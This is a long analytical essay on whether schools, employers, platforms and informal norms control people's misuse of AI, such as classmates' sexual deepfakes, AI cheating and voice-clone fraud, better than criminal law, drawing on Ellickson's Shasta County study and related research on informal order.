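# When local institutions control AI misuse better than criminal law

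## Norms, institutional rules and statutes, and the AI misuse they face

AI misuse is a person's use of an AI tool to harm others, deceive them or gain an unfair advantage. It does not include AI systems acting on their own. Schools, universities, employers and online platforms handle a good deal of misuse by their own members and users under their own rules. Meanwhile, legislatures have been creating new offences. In 2025, at least half of US states passed laws on deepfakes (realistic but fabricated images or recordings), according to PBS's *Rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem for schools*. The two responses overlap, and it is not obvious when a school or platform handles a case better than police and courts would.

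Norms, institutional rules and statutes can all apply to the same misuse. If a pupil makes a fake nude of a classmate, friends can shun him, the head teacher can exclude him, the platform can close his account and a juvenile court can sentence him, all at once. Two Associated Press reporters, Hollingsworth and Brook (2025), followed such a case at a middle school in Lafourche Parish, Louisiana. Sexual deepfakes, which are fake nude or sexual images of real people made without their consent, were circulating there on Snapchat, an app that deletes messages seconds after someone views them. One morning, girls who had heard about the images went to the guidance counsellor. A sheriff's deputy assigned to the school searched social media and found nothing, and the principal doubted that the images existed. On the bus home, a 13-year-old girl saw a boy showing them to a friend. She hit him and called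 on others to join in.

The school district expelled her, and the school board let her return about ten weeks after the fight. The sheriff's department did not charge her. It charged one boy with ten counts under a new state law three weeks after the fight, and brought the same charges against a second boy in December. The superintendent called the public account of the case one-sided. The district declined to say whether it had disciplined anyone for the images, citing privacy law.

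### Five sources of control

Robert Ellickson, a law professor at Yale, developed a classification that fits these responses. His book *Order Without Law* (1991) identified five sources of control over a person's behaviour, which he later restated in *When Civil Society Uses an Iron Fist*. The book studied ranchers and farmers in a Californian county who, as Caplan (1992) summarises it, found the law so costly to learn and use that they relied on common-sense norms instead. The last column below applies the five sources to Lafourche Parish.

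| Source of control | Rules | Sanction | In Lafourche Parish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself | Personal ethics | Guilt | No pupil owned up to the images |
| The other party | Norms, contracts | Retaliation and other self-help | The girl hit the boy |
| Social forces | Norms | Gossip, ostracism | Pupils mocked the girls; Facebook users demanded punishment for the fight |
| Organisations | The organisation's own rules | Fines, suspension, expulsion | The school district expelled the girl |
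| Government | Law | Enforcement by the state | The sheriff's department charged two boys |

The five categories in the classification may not work toward the same end. In Lafourche Parish, the gossip targeted the girls in the pictures, and one of them received the heaviest school penalty on public record.

Ellickson's example is the Uruguayan striker Luis Suárez, who bit an Italian defender, Giorgio Chiellini, at the 2014 World Cup. Brazilian prosecutors could have brought a case, Chiellini could have sued, and opponents could have roughed Suárez up in later matches. Two years later, Ellickson knew of no one who had done any of these things. FIFA, football's governing association, banned Suárez from football for four months and from Uruguay's next nine matches, and fined him 100,000 Swiss francs. An arbitration court upheld the penalties within two months of the bite.

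Ellickson uses the term "controller-selecting rules" for the laws, bylaws and customs that steer a dispute towards one controller and away from others. Custom among the Californian ranchers forbade suing a neighbour over trespassing cattle but allowed a lawsuit after a car had hit an animal on the highway. Football fans broadly agreed that FIFA should deal with the bite. No such agreement has formed about sexual deepfakes among pupils. *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that many US states had criminalised such material but that most of them had not settled how schools should handle children who make it. The brief also recommended that states clarify whether teachers must report these incidents.

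### Why a school code is not an informal norm

An informal norm is a rule that people enforce through approval, gossip, retaliation or exclusion, without an official body. An institutional rule is a written rule that a school, employer, profession or platform makes and enforces on its own members or users. Together they make up local control. A criminal statute is a law that makes conduct an offence, and police, prosecutors and courts enforce it.

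School discipline is less formal than a court, but it belongs with institutional rules rather than norms, as English law shows. Suppose a pupil makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate at home on a Saturday. If his friends stop speaking to him, they enforce an unwritten norm that nobody has special authority to apply. If the head teacher suspends him, she applies a written code that Parliament requires her to have. Section 89 of the Education and Inspections Act 2006 obliges head teachers to make rules with disciplinary penalties, to work in particular against all forms of bullying, and to bring the rules to the attention of pupils, parents and staff at least once a year. Within reason, the code may also cover what pupils do away from the premises, so it can cover the Saturday image. The Act leaves the governors and the head teacher to set the standard of acceptable behaviour.

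In England, possessing or distributing AI-generated sexual images of children is a criminal offence. Since September 2026 national guidance has required schools to treat such images as a safeguarding incident, as they already do with real photographs, according to Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images*. American school codes also rest on legislation. According to *State Laws*, a US government overview of anti-bullying law, most states require schools to adopt a bullying policy and procedures for investigating incidents, but generally do not specify the consequences for the bully.

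A state school does not quite fit Ellickson's classification, since by organisations he meant non-state bodies. Its code still works like an organisation's rule, because school staff or a school panel apply it to the school's own pupils and the heaviest penalty is removal from the school.

In *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of Ellickson's *Order Without Law*, the anthropologist Barbara Yngvesson argued that law and neighbourliness cannot be separated, and faulted Ellickson for a theory that puts them in separate spheres. She pointed out that the Californian ranchers and their neighbours lobbied, petitioned and sued as well as making friendly telephone calls about stray cattle. Ellickson allows for feedback between law and custom, so the dispute is partly one of emphasis. School codes support Yngvesson's view, however. Comparing local control with criminal law means comparing a head teacher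 who applies a code required by statute with a prosecutor who applies a criminal offence, and both rely on law.

### Three kinds of AI misuse

Local institutions' ability to control AI misuse depends heavily on the offender's relationship to the victim and to the institution, and misuse falls into three kinds on that basis.

Some misuse, such as making sexual deepfakes of classmates or a fake recording of a colleague, harms a person the offender knows. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, also lists defamation, blackmail and the abuse of intimate partners among the uses of such fakes. Offender and victim often share a school, a workplace or a circle of friends, so somebody nearby usually has some power over the offender. The two may even belong to what Ellickson called a close-knit group, whose members have power over one another and in which news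 of conduct travels easily. A school year group meets the condition about news better than the one about power. In Lafourche Parish, news of the pictures spread through the school, but the girls could do very little about them.

When a student hands in a machine-written essay or a professional submits citations to sources that do not exist, the harm is spread over honest competitors, readers and clients, and there may be no single victim with a reason to retaliate. The body that awards the degree or licence can impose the most important sanction, though organisations do not always want such cases. Ellickson imagines a scholar accusing a fellow member of the American Law and Economics Association of plagiarism before that body. He predicts that its officers would decline to investigate and leave the accuser to other remedies, such as academic gossip. This is a conjecture about one learned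 society with little capacity to investigate. A university is in a much stronger position because it sets the work and can take back the degree.

Harm by strangers at scale covers fraud with cloned voices or invented identities, and anonymous channels that share sexual deepfakes of people their members have never met. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on internet crime in 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses, or roughly $40,000 a complaint. The offender and the victim have no school or employer in common, and gossip cannot damage the reputation of a swindler whose name nobody knows, so control falls to the police and to the platforms and banks that the swindler has to use.

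Sexual deepfakes can come from inside or outside a victim's institution. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined downloadable image models that depict particular people and found that the targets ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with no significant following. A victim who finds a fake of herself may therefore not know whether a classmate or a stranger made it, or which institution to approach.

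### What AI changed

All these wrongs are older than AI, but AI has made them cheaper, faster and easier to commit, and it lets one person reach more victims. Realistic fakes used to require some technical ability, whereas nudify apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, require none. Stanford HAI notes that these apps work quickly and on many people in succession. Two Pennsylvania boys, both 14 at the time, admitted making about 350 images of at least 59 girls under 18, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Teens get probation after using AI to create fake nudes of classmates* (2026). *Deepfakes on Demand* counted almost 35,000 deepfake models with close to 15 million downloads since late 2022. Of the more than 2,000 that the researchers analysed in detail, 96% targeted women.

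Fraud has changed in the same way. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), trust-and-safety staff, who deal with abuse on online services, said that AI had increased the volume and speed of harmful content in every area they worked in. Voice clones have become hard to recognise. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, listeners mistook the clone for the real speaker 80% of the time.

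Taking an image down has also become less final. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that after a sexual deepfake is removed, an offender can remake or alter it and post it on another platform, and the victim may have to prove that it is fake. The US Take It Down Act is one legislative response. A school hearing held three weeks later may settle what happens to the pupil, but it comes too late to contain the image.

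### What "works better" means

One response can beat another on one count and lose on the next. Five measures cover most of what people argue about:

1. How often the misuse happens. Prevention and deterrence both aim at this.
2. How fast the response stops the image, recording or false claim from spreading.
3. What the victim gets, from being believed to removal of the material, safety at school or work, and sometimes compensation.
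4. How often the response punishes the wrong person, who may be an innocent suspect or a victim who hit back.
5. Side effects on the offender and on others, such as lost schooling, a criminal record or a reluctance among witnesses to come forward.

The measures give different results in Lafourche Parish. The criminal charges were against boys whom the girls' side held responsible, but came far too late to affect the spread of the images. The school was on the scene from early morning and could have acted within hours, but it failed to find the images. Its best-documented penalty was to remove from class a girl who appeared in them. Her father said she then needed therapy for depression and anxiety. Defenders of the district can answer that she led a group attack on another pupil, which no school could ignore.

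Harsh penalties can also undermine prevention. In The Markup's *Kids are making deepfakes of each other and laws aren't keeping up* (2025), Lindsay Hawthorne of the child-protection nonprofit Enough Abuse said that prosecutors who must choose between penalties designed for adults and no charge will mostly choose no charge. Hawthorne added that when prosecutors have discretion over charges, they are more likely to charge young people of colour and LGBTQ+ youth. If this is right, a harsh law may deter few pupils and still harm some groups more than others.

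### Cases handled and misuse committed

The weakest evidence is on how often misuse happens, because most available figures count cases that some institution handled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that most of what researchers know about harmful fakes comes from incident databases, and that embarrassment and fear of further harm keep people from reporting. The FBI concedes that its total for AI-assisted fraud could be too low, as iTnews reported in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tried to adjust for unreported cases and put the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also a little over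 seven times the reported losses. This suggests that the federation applied the same multiplier to every type of crime, in which case its AI estimate adds no information about how many victims of AI fraud don't report it.

Growth figures have the same weakness. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, recorded 8,111 AI-generated child sexual abuse images and videos from 498 reports in 2025, up 154% in a year, according to its *Child sexual abuse material generated by artificial intelligence* (2026). The rise could reflect more material, more vigilant reporters, or both.

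Surveys avoid the reporting problem, but those that ask about awareness can count one notorious incident in a large school hundreds of times. Education Week (2026) cites a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology in which 15% of pupils at US public schools knew of a sexually explicit deepfake of someone connected with their school. In an English poll published by Schools Week, 23% of secondary teachers knew of a pupil who had made an AI sexual image of a classmate. Asking people about their own experience is better. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made non-consensual intimate images of them, though this figure omits victims who never found out. After 52 interviews that ended in early 2025, Stanford HAI judged the prevalence in American schools unclear but apparently "not overwhelmingly high".

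Counts of expulsions, charges and takedowns are poor measures of prevention. A school that encourages pupils to come forward will record more incidents than one that dismisses their reports, and a new offence will lead to prosecutions whether or not pupils change their behaviour.

### Three positions

Supporters of local control argue that the people and institutions around an offender notice misuse sooner, act faster and do less lasting damage than police and courts. Supporters of criminal law argue that serious harm calls for public condemnation and for powers that schools don't have. In Pennsylvania, state senator Tracy Pennycuick told PublicSource that lawmakers pressed for a new statute after the district attorney told them the classmates' images were not illegal under the old ones. Others want a legal duty to act, under which a school or platform that fails to respond to misuse faces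 a penalty or a lawsuit. Stanford HAI takes a position between local control and a legal duty to act. It advises against relying on criminal punishment for minors and wants states to spell out what schools must do.

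## The case for local control: what studies of informal order found

The case for local control draws on field studies of groups that keep order with little help from courts. Members can easily punish an offender by withholding things he wants from them. In *The Irrelevance of Law*, published in *Reason*, the economist David Friedman read Ellickson's *Order Without Law* as showing that people often resolve conflicts in ways that work considerably better than the legal system. Some scholars have turned the finding into policy advice. *Social Norms as a Substitute for Law* proposes a "norm-based minimalism". Its strong version leaves a matter to norms alone, and its weaker versions let the state codify existing customs or make small corrections to them.

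These studies are about stray cattle, factory orders, diamonds and irrigation water. They apply to AI misuse only to the extent that a school, a profession or a website resembles the groups the researchers observed.

### Stray cattle in Shasta County

Ellickson's study started from a thought experiment by the economist Ronald Coase about a rancher whose cattle stray into a farmer's crops. Coase argued that if the two can bargain at no cost, they will use the land the same way whether or not the law makes the rancher pay for the damage. Ellickson wanted to know whether real neighbours behave like this, so he looked for a place where the rule varied. He chose Shasta County in northern California, where the elected Board of Supervisors has had the power since 1945 to switch districts from one rule to the other.

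Under the "open range" rule, which covers most of the county, a rancher owes nothing when his cattle wander onto a neighbour's unfenced land. He is liable, however, if he drives cattle onto the land on purpose, or if they break through a "lawful fence", which for a wire fence means at least three tight strands of barbed wire. Once the board closes the range in a district, he must pay for the damage his stray cattle do there, however careful he was. Owners of goats and pigs are liable everywhere.

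*Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) reports on 73 interviews, most of them from the summer of 1982. Ellickson spoke to 28 landowners: 11 cattle ranchers, 4 farmers and 13 owners of "ranchettes", small rural plots that seldom provide a living. He also interviewed 50 people who dealt with disputes over cattle through their work, including judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials. Five people belonged to both groups. He checked the interviewees' accounts against court files and aerial photographs. The landowners were not a random sample, because he sought out people who had owned cattle, suffered trespasses or fought over the range rules. He also suspected that a few made their own conduct sound better than it was.

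The neighbours knew little trespass law. Of 25 landowners, 21 could say correctly whether their land lay in open or closed range, but a political fight over that question had just taken place nearby. Most wrongly thought a rancher in open range is never liable. The professionals did worse in some respects. Judges, lawyers and adjusters assumed that a closed-range rancher pays only if he was negligent, and one adjuster believed the whole county was closed.

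In both kinds of range, nearly everyone followed the norm that an owner is responsible for his animals. A landowner who finds a stray telephones the owner, who apologises and fetches it. In return, the landowner puts up with minor damage, and may feed a stray for months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, without asking for money. Most residents expected to be on both sides of such incidents. They also dealt with one another over water, fences, social events and the volunteer fire department, and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom across all these dealings. Larry Brennan (the names are pseudonyms) lost six or seven tons of hay, worth $300 to $500, to the cattle of a large rancher, Frank Ellis. Ellis offered him hay from his own barn. Brennan declined, partly because he had stacked the bales in an unfenced area and partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt.

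Repeat offenders faced escalating sanctions. The mildest was gossip, which worried families who had lived in the area for generations and meant to stay. Next, a victim might herd the cattle to a place where their owner would have trouble collecting them, or threaten to kill the animals. Six landowners volunteered that they had made such threats, and Ellickson identified two people who had shot cattle. One rancher told a law enforcement official that he wanted to castrate a trespassing bull. The official promised to have "deaf ears", and the rancher said he then castrated it. After self-help, a victim could complain to county officials, then informally ask for money, and finally sue. In most years nobody in the county sued over trespass.

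Gossip had no effect on Ellis, who had built up a herd of two to three thousand animals and seemed not to care what his neighbours thought. They reported him to the Cattlemen's Association, and he ignored that too. A ranchette owner, Doug Heinz, seized three of his cattle, boarded them for three months and sued him for $750. Ellis sued back for $11,500, alleging among other things that Heinz had shot two of his cows, which Heinz denied. They settled for $400, which Ellis's insurer paid, without establishing who had shot the cows. Ellis agreed to fence part of his land after a county supervisor threatened to support closing the range. The episode shows that self-help does not work on a person who doesn't care about his reputation, and that it provides no reliable way to find out who did what.

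### Strangers, insurers and large sums

People were much more willing to go to court over collisions between cars and cattle than over trespass. Ranchers believed that in open range "the motorist buys the cow", meaning that the driver bears the loss. According to an anonymous review of Ellickson's book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the range rule has almost no legal effect on such accidents, and ranchers who ended up in court either settled or lost. One couple lost $100,000 because they had too little insurance when a motorist hit three of their cattle in open range. In *Shively v. Dye Creek Cattle Company*, a motorist who had hit a black Angus bull lying in his lane on Highway 44 sued the company that owned the bull, alleging that the company should have known about the high rate of such accidents there. Ranchers also sued motorists. Yngvesson recounts that two brothers repeatedly took motorists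 to small claims court for the price of dead cattle. Ellickson thought the brothers deviated from local norms, but he found their suits less out of place because the defendants were outsiders, mostly truckers.

Ellickson attributed the difference to social distance, the size of the stakes and the chance to pass costs on to somebody else. A rancher and a passing driver will probably never meet again, so gossip would have little effect and neither can call in a favour later. A badly injured driver needs more money than goodwill could repay. Where an insurer pays, the claimant takes little from the rancher personally, and the insurer has no neighbourly reason to settle gently. Trespass claims between neighbours seldom reached insurers. The two companies most likely to cover them received fewer than ten a year from the whole county, typically after a family's horse had trampled someone's shrubs.

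By these tests, fraud with a cloned voice resembles the highway collision, while cheating by a student who will spend three more years in the same department is closer to the dispute over a stray cow.

### What Ellickson's hypothesis covers

Based on Shasta County and several smaller cases, Ellickson hypothesised that members of a close-knit group develop and maintain norms that maximise the total welfare they get from their everyday dealings with one another. He meant this as a prediction about what groups do, and did not recommend norms over law in general.

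Ellickson also restricted his hypothesis in ways that matter for AI misuse. It covers only "everyday dealings", which presuppose ground rules against violence, theft and enslavement, and it does not explain how groups arrive at those rules. A fake nude of a classmate is arguably a violation of the person, in which case the hypothesis gives no reason to expect pupils to handle it well. Plagiarism fits the hypothesis better. *Among the Tribes of Shasta County* (1993), a review essay by Robert Merges, points out that the hypothesis also leaves out charity and assumes that norms do not aim to redistribute wealth.

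Welfare here means what an ordinary member would lose or gain, because neighbours cannot know exactly how much each person is affected. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer gives the example of a person who is unusually sensitive to noise and gets no more protection than anyone else. A girl from a strict religious family may suffer far more than her classmates from the same fake image, and a norm that fits the average pupil will undervalue her loss. The reviewer also points out that a researcher who infers a group's values from its norms will naturally find that the norms serve those values. A fair test would measure the values separately, which Ellickson could do only by rough judgement.

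### Manufacturers, diamond dealers and commoners

Evidence from business came earlier, in Stewart Macaulay's *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963). Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers in Wisconsin, mostly connected with manufacturing, without a fixed questionnaire. The businessmen planned their exchanges with some care but seldom invoked contract law when something went wrong. All ten purchasing agents he asked expected to be able to cancel an order if they covered the seller's main expenses, although the law would usually have entitled the seller to its lost profit as well. One packaging manufacturer checked its orders for five days in each of four years and found that 60 to 75% had no agreed terms with the customer, or no binding contract at all. The businessmen kept their word because they wanted further orders and because news of bad conduct spread. Lawsuits came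 when the relationship was already over, for instance after a manufacturer had dropped a dealer.

Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes a more formal arrangement. She interviewed diamond traders and studied the bylaws and arbitration procedures of the Diamond Dealers Club in New York, whose members handled most of the rough diamonds entering the United States. Dealers routinely traded valuable stones on a handshake. Members had to bring disputes to the club's arbitrators, and the club could fine or expel a member who went to court instead. The club received about 150 disputes a year and settled roughly 85% of them by conciliation, before a hearing. If a dealer failed to pay an award, the club posted his photograph in its trading hall and notified diamond exchanges around the world. Dealers could not trade without a good reputation, so this was usually enough to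 make them pay.

The diamond club enforced written institutional rules, while the ranchers relied on informal norms. Richman (2012) complains that scholars have conflated such mechanisms because they understood too little about the advantages and drawbacks of each. A school's disciplinary panel is more like the diamond club than the ranchers.

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) compared communities that had managed a shared pasture, forest, fishery or water supply for centuries, such as the Swiss village of Törbel and several farming villages in Japan, with others whose arrangements had failed or remained fragile. One of the eight design principles she drew from the successful cases is graduated sanctions, which start small for a first offence and rise with repetition and seriousness. In the Japanese village of Hirano, guards who caught somebody taking too much from the commons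 could demand a little cash and sake, while a persistent offender risked losing access altogether. Ostrom argued that almost anyone may break a rule under pressure, and that a small penalty reminds the offender of the rule and reassures everybody else that it is enforced, without driving out a member the group needs. In the successful communities, users also helped write the rules and monitors answered to them, which is often not the case in schools.

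### Why exclusion can hold people to a norm

The cases have a common mechanism, which the theory of repeated games expresses in one condition. A repeated game is a situation in which the same people face the same choices over and over. Suppose that breaking a norm brings a one-off gain G. The others find out with probability q. If they do, they exclude the offender from the next period onwards, and he loses L in every period. People care less about the future than the present, so a loss one period away counts for only δ of its full size, where δ lies between 0 and 1, a loss two periods away counts for δ², and so on. The whole stream of losses is then worth

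δL + δ²L + δ³L + … = δ/(1−δ) × L

and a person who weighs gains against losses keeps the norm when

G ≤ q × δ/(1−δ) × L.

Two invented cases show how much the chance of discovery and the weight on the future matter. In a school class where pupils see each other daily, suppose q is 0.6, δ is 0.9 and L is 1. The right-hand side is 0.6 × 9 × 1 = 5.4, so a pupil will resist any temptation worth less than about five periods of good company. In an anonymous chat channel, suppose q is 0.05, δ is 0.5 and L is still 1. The right-hand side is then 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05, so the threat of exclusion stops almost nothing. The first result is 108 times the second, with a factor of 12 from the chance of discovery and a factor of 9 from the weight on the future.

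Small changes can bring a class close to the channel. A pupil in his last term has little future at the school, and if his δ drops to 0.5, the threshold falls from 5.4 to 0.6. If δ stays at 0.9 but classmates shun him for only two periods, the sum is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, and the threshold is about 1. In the formula, doubling the chance of discovery has the same effect as doubling the loss, though research on deterrence suggests that people respond more to the likelihood of a penalty than to its size. AI tools raise the other side of the inequality, the gain from faking an image or an essay, by removing most of the effort it once took.

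The formula assumes that the group wants to punish. In a channel whose members trade sexual deepfakes, making one brings approval, so L is negative and the group's norms encourage the harm. The formula also assumes that people are willing to exclude an offender. The ranchers lost almost nothing by gossiping, but a pupil who drops a popular friend may lose other friends too.

### Seven conditions

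The field studies and the inequality together suggest seven conditions under which local control should work. Repeat dealings keep δ high, shared information raises q, and usable sanctions raise L. Modest stakes keep G low and the harm small enough for an apology or a returned favour to make up for it. The other three conditions determine whether anyone will apply the sanction, and to whom. Power has to be spread out, so that victims have something to withhold from offenders. The harm has to stay inside the group, because otherwise members have little reason to prevent it. Members also have to agree that the act is wrong.

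The table sets the cattle disputes beside a sexual deepfake that one pupil makes of another.

| Condition | Cattle trespass in Shasta County | Sexual deepfake within a school year |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat dealings | Neighbours for decades | Daily contact, until they leave school |
| Shared information | Brands identify the owner; news travels by telephone | News of the image travels fast; its maker may stay unknown |
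| Usable sanctions | Gossip, refused favours, cattle driven off | Shunning, if the maker's own friends join in |
| Spread-out power | Most neighbours can retaliate; newcomers less so | Victims often have little hold over the maker |
| Harm inside the group | Usually | Only until someone posts the image elsewhere |
| Modest stakes | Usually under $100 | Serious, and hard to undo |
| Agreement that the act is wrong | Nearly universal | Uncertain, since some pupils mock the victim |

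The deepfake case partly meets the first two conditions and meets the last two poorly. Written school rules can supply some of what pupils lack, especially a sanction that doesn't depend on the offender's friends, but they cannot make the stakes modest.

AI cheating raises a different problem with agreement. *Norms in Law and Economics* repeats Ellickson's observation that "norm" can mean either what people normally do or what they must do to avoid punishment. If most of a class uses a chatbot for essays, cheating may be a norm in the first sense even though the university forbids it, and students are unlikely to punish each other for it.

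### Unequal neighbours

Yngvesson doubted that Shasta County was close-knit. Ranchette owners had arrived recently and had weaker ties to county officials than the ranching families did. Officials mostly discouraged trespass victims from pursuing claims, by talking about cattlemen's open-range rights. A newcomer who absorbed the damage may have had no better option, since a criminal court would probably have dismissed the complaint as trivial and a civil suit could easily have cost more than it recovered. She also objected that the evidence on gossip consists of residents' own accounts. Brigham (1993), in *Order without Lawyers*, argued that law had shaped these relations before any trespass dispute arose, because property law had made some residents established ranchers and others new owners of small plots.

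The content of the norm counts against part of this objection. If the ranchers had simply imposed a norm that suited them, custom in open range would have required neighbours to build fences. Instead, most ranchers took responsibility for their cattle even where the law excused them. Half of the landowners Ellickson quoted on their reluctance to claim money or sue owned land in closed range, where they had the stronger legal position.

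The objection has more force where one party needs nothing from the other, as Ellis needed nothing from his neighbours until the county stepped in. Many boys who make sexual deepfakes likewise need nothing from their victims. Silence after such an incident is therefore poor evidence that pupils have settled the matter among themselves, just as a lack of lawsuits in Shasta County could reflect either contentment or resignation.

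### Norms that serve their members badly, or outsiders worse

Eric Posner, a law professor, challenged the hypothesis itself. In *Law, Economics, and Inefficient Norms*, he argued that under a variety of plausible conditions the norms of close-knit groups are likely to be inefficient, leaving members worse off than they could be. A norm can outlast the circumstances that produced it because no one has the authority to repeal it. Academic and legal readers' habit of trusting one another's citations may be a current example. The habit saved time when inventing a convincing source took effort, but AI has made it almost effortless.

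Defenders can answer that statutes go out of date too, and that groups sometimes adapt quickly. Ellickson's second main example was whaling, where crews needed a rule for a whale that one ship harpooned and another killed. A right whale, which swims weakly, belonged to the ship whose line held it. Sperm whales often broke free, so the ship that landed the first harpoon kept its claim as long as it stayed in fresh pursuit. Friedman noted that whalers changed their norms fairly fast as they turned to new species. But he and Caplan faulted Ellickson for not explaining why efficient norms should prevail over inefficient ones. Friedman conjectured that small groups adopt a good norm, prosper, and attract recruits and imitators. If so, a norm that benefits a group only when everybody follows it will not arise. Whaling fits this conjecture, since whalers agreed on who owned a carcass but had no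 norm limiting the catch, and they hunted one species after another nearly to extinction.

Informal norms can also harm people outside the group. Ellickson asked law professors about photocopying for their classes, and almost all admitted to copying more than copyright law allowed, though they avoided copying large parts of books. He reasoned that articles earned their authors almost nothing while books paid royalties to fellow academics, so the norm protected colleagues and left publishers to bear the loss. A profession that polices AI misuse among its own members might likewise treat an offence against a colleague more strictly than one against a client.

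### Groups of near-strangers

Most of this research looked at people who know each other. The law professor Lior Strahilevitz asked whether norms can also hold in "loose-knit" groups, whose members either do not expect to meet again or cannot find out how others have behaved. He suggested that cooperation might be just as common there, though it would depend on other mechanisms. He also described "intermediate-knit" groups, in which a person is a stranger to most members but has companions nearby who can see what he does and will meet him again. A large secondary school fits this description. A boy may not care what 1,200 pupils think of him, but he usually cares what the five who eat lunch with him think. Whether those five laugh at a fake image or object to it may therefore matter more than what the rest of his year thinks.

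Strahilevitz also studied file-sharing networks, where users who would never meet uploaded music for one another. In his account, the software encouraged this by showing the people who shared files and hiding the many who only took them, which made the community look more generous than it was. This weakens the claim that norms require repeat dealings, and gives platforms some hope of encouraging norms among strangers through design. But the file-sharers cooperated at the expense of copyright holders, and members of a channel that trades sexual deepfakes can likewise cooperate at the expense of the women in the pictures.

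### The dispute over the Maghribi traders

The economist Avner Greif studied letters from the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and entrusted goods to agents in distant ports. Greif argued that the traders shared news of dishonest agents and collectively refused to employ them. In his main example, an agent in Jerusalem was accused of embezzlement, and merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he compensated the victim. If Greif is right, gossip and exclusion can protect trade without courts, even between people who live weeks of travel apart.

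Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2012) reexamined the letters and rejected this account. They found no good evidence of a closed coalition that punished cheats collectively. In their reading, the traders also did business with outsiders and used the courts as well as personal reputation, and the injured merchant and his close associates put most of the pressure on a dishonest agent. Greif replied that many of the lawsuits they cited had nothing to do with long-distance trade, and that the law had only a marginal role in relations with agents.

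The dispute is about how to interpret a small number of letters, and it matters most for the questions of shared information and usable sanctions. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, even merchants who wrote to each other constantly did not rely on exclusion alone. Bernstein's dealers could also turn to the courts, since a New York court would enforce their club's arbitration awards. In Greif's account, too, sanctions were limited, because the traders could punish an agent only by withholding future business, which would not deter one who no longer wanted it.

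## The case for criminal law

In the winter of 2024–25, a woman in Ohio began to receive threatening texts from unknown numbers, along with nude pictures of herself, some real and some AI fakes. She told her friends, and one of them, a man she had dated named James Strahler, offered to leave his phone on so she could always reach him. *Fake Images and Real Victims*, Beck's account for the newsletter Court Watch, reports that Strahler was the sender and admitted it when local police questioned him. They arrested him, and a protection order barred him from contacting her. Three months later her co-workers began to receive the images. The harassment ended only in June 2025, when he was under arrest on federal charges.

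The sanctions that worked on Ellickson's ranchers could not have worked here. Gossip was no use while the victim was still confiding in the culprit, before she knew he was responsible, and once she knew, she had nothing left to withhold from him. A good part of the disagreement over criminal law arises because its supporters tend to have an offender like Strahler in mind, while its opponents tend to think of a 14-year-old boy.

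### Who asked for new offences

Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate used AI to make sexual images of her. She and other young victims testified to Congress, and Senator Ted Cruz introduced the bill that became the Take It Down Act. Other families went to state legislatures. One mother told lawmakers, according to the Florida television station Action News Jax, "We took a stand, and my daughter took back her dignity." In 404 Media's *No One Knows How to Deal With 'Student-on-Student' AI CSAM* (child sexual abuse material), a mother says she was shocked because she had expected something like a crude Photoshop job: "It looks just like her." RAINN, an American anti-sexual-violence organisation, argues that the harm repeats with every copy and that states must rewrite their laws.

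Legislators told Stanford HAI about prosecutors who could not bring charges over AI images and about constituents whose daughters were victims. Public Citizen, a consumer group that drafted a model law, said people often assume existing law covers this kind of abuse, but it generally does not.

In *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (2014), the American law professors Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks made the legal argument for criminalization before AI fakes were common. They pointed out that a victim who sues must pay a lawyer, and that the man she sues often has no money to pay damages. Stalking and harassment statutes usually require repeated conduct, so a man who posts one picture once can escape them.

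The case as a whole runs as follows:

1. Making or spreading a sexual deepfake wrongs the public as well as the person in it.
2. A criminal offence makes that judgement known to everyone.
3. Only the state can search devices, compel evidence and reach offenders who are strangers to their victims.
4. A victim's protection should not depend on which school she attends.
5. Institutions that handle cases against their own members tend to protect themselves.
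6. Therefore legislatures should make sexual deepfakes a crime, and institutions should pass the cases to the police.

The conclusion makes separate claims about statutes and referral, and a reader can accept one without the other. A state may want the offence in its criminal law and still prefer that schools deal with most 14-year-olds who commit it.

### A wrong against the public

The criminologist Nils Christie argued in *Conflicts as Property* (1977) that the state and its lawyers steal conflicts from the people involved, who lose the chance to work out for themselves what happened and what should follow. On his view, a meeting in the head teacher's office may be better than a trial. Sandra Marshall and Antony Duff argued instead, in *Criminalization and Sharing Wrongs* (1998), that when somebody attacks a member of a community, the other members can properly treat the wrong as theirs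 too. By calling the offender to account together, they spare the victim from having to pursue him alone.

Sexual deepfakes fit this account fairly well. Their targets are overwhelmingly women and girls, so a fake of one pupil gives other girls at the school reason to fear the same. But a school is also a community, and a head teacher who excludes a boy for making the image acts for that community as well as for the girl in it. The account therefore shows that someone in authority should respond, but it is a much weaker argument for requiring a prosecutor.

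### What an offence declares

Citron argued in 2009 that law changes how people see abuse of women. Many people regarded domestic violence and sexual harassment at work as trivial or private until the law treated them as wrongs, and she expected law to change attitudes to online harassment in the same way. There is some evidence that pupils need such a signal from the law. According to 404 Media, Stanford's researchers heard that children may know that making the images is wrong but still think it is legal, because otherwise "there wouldn't be an app for it".

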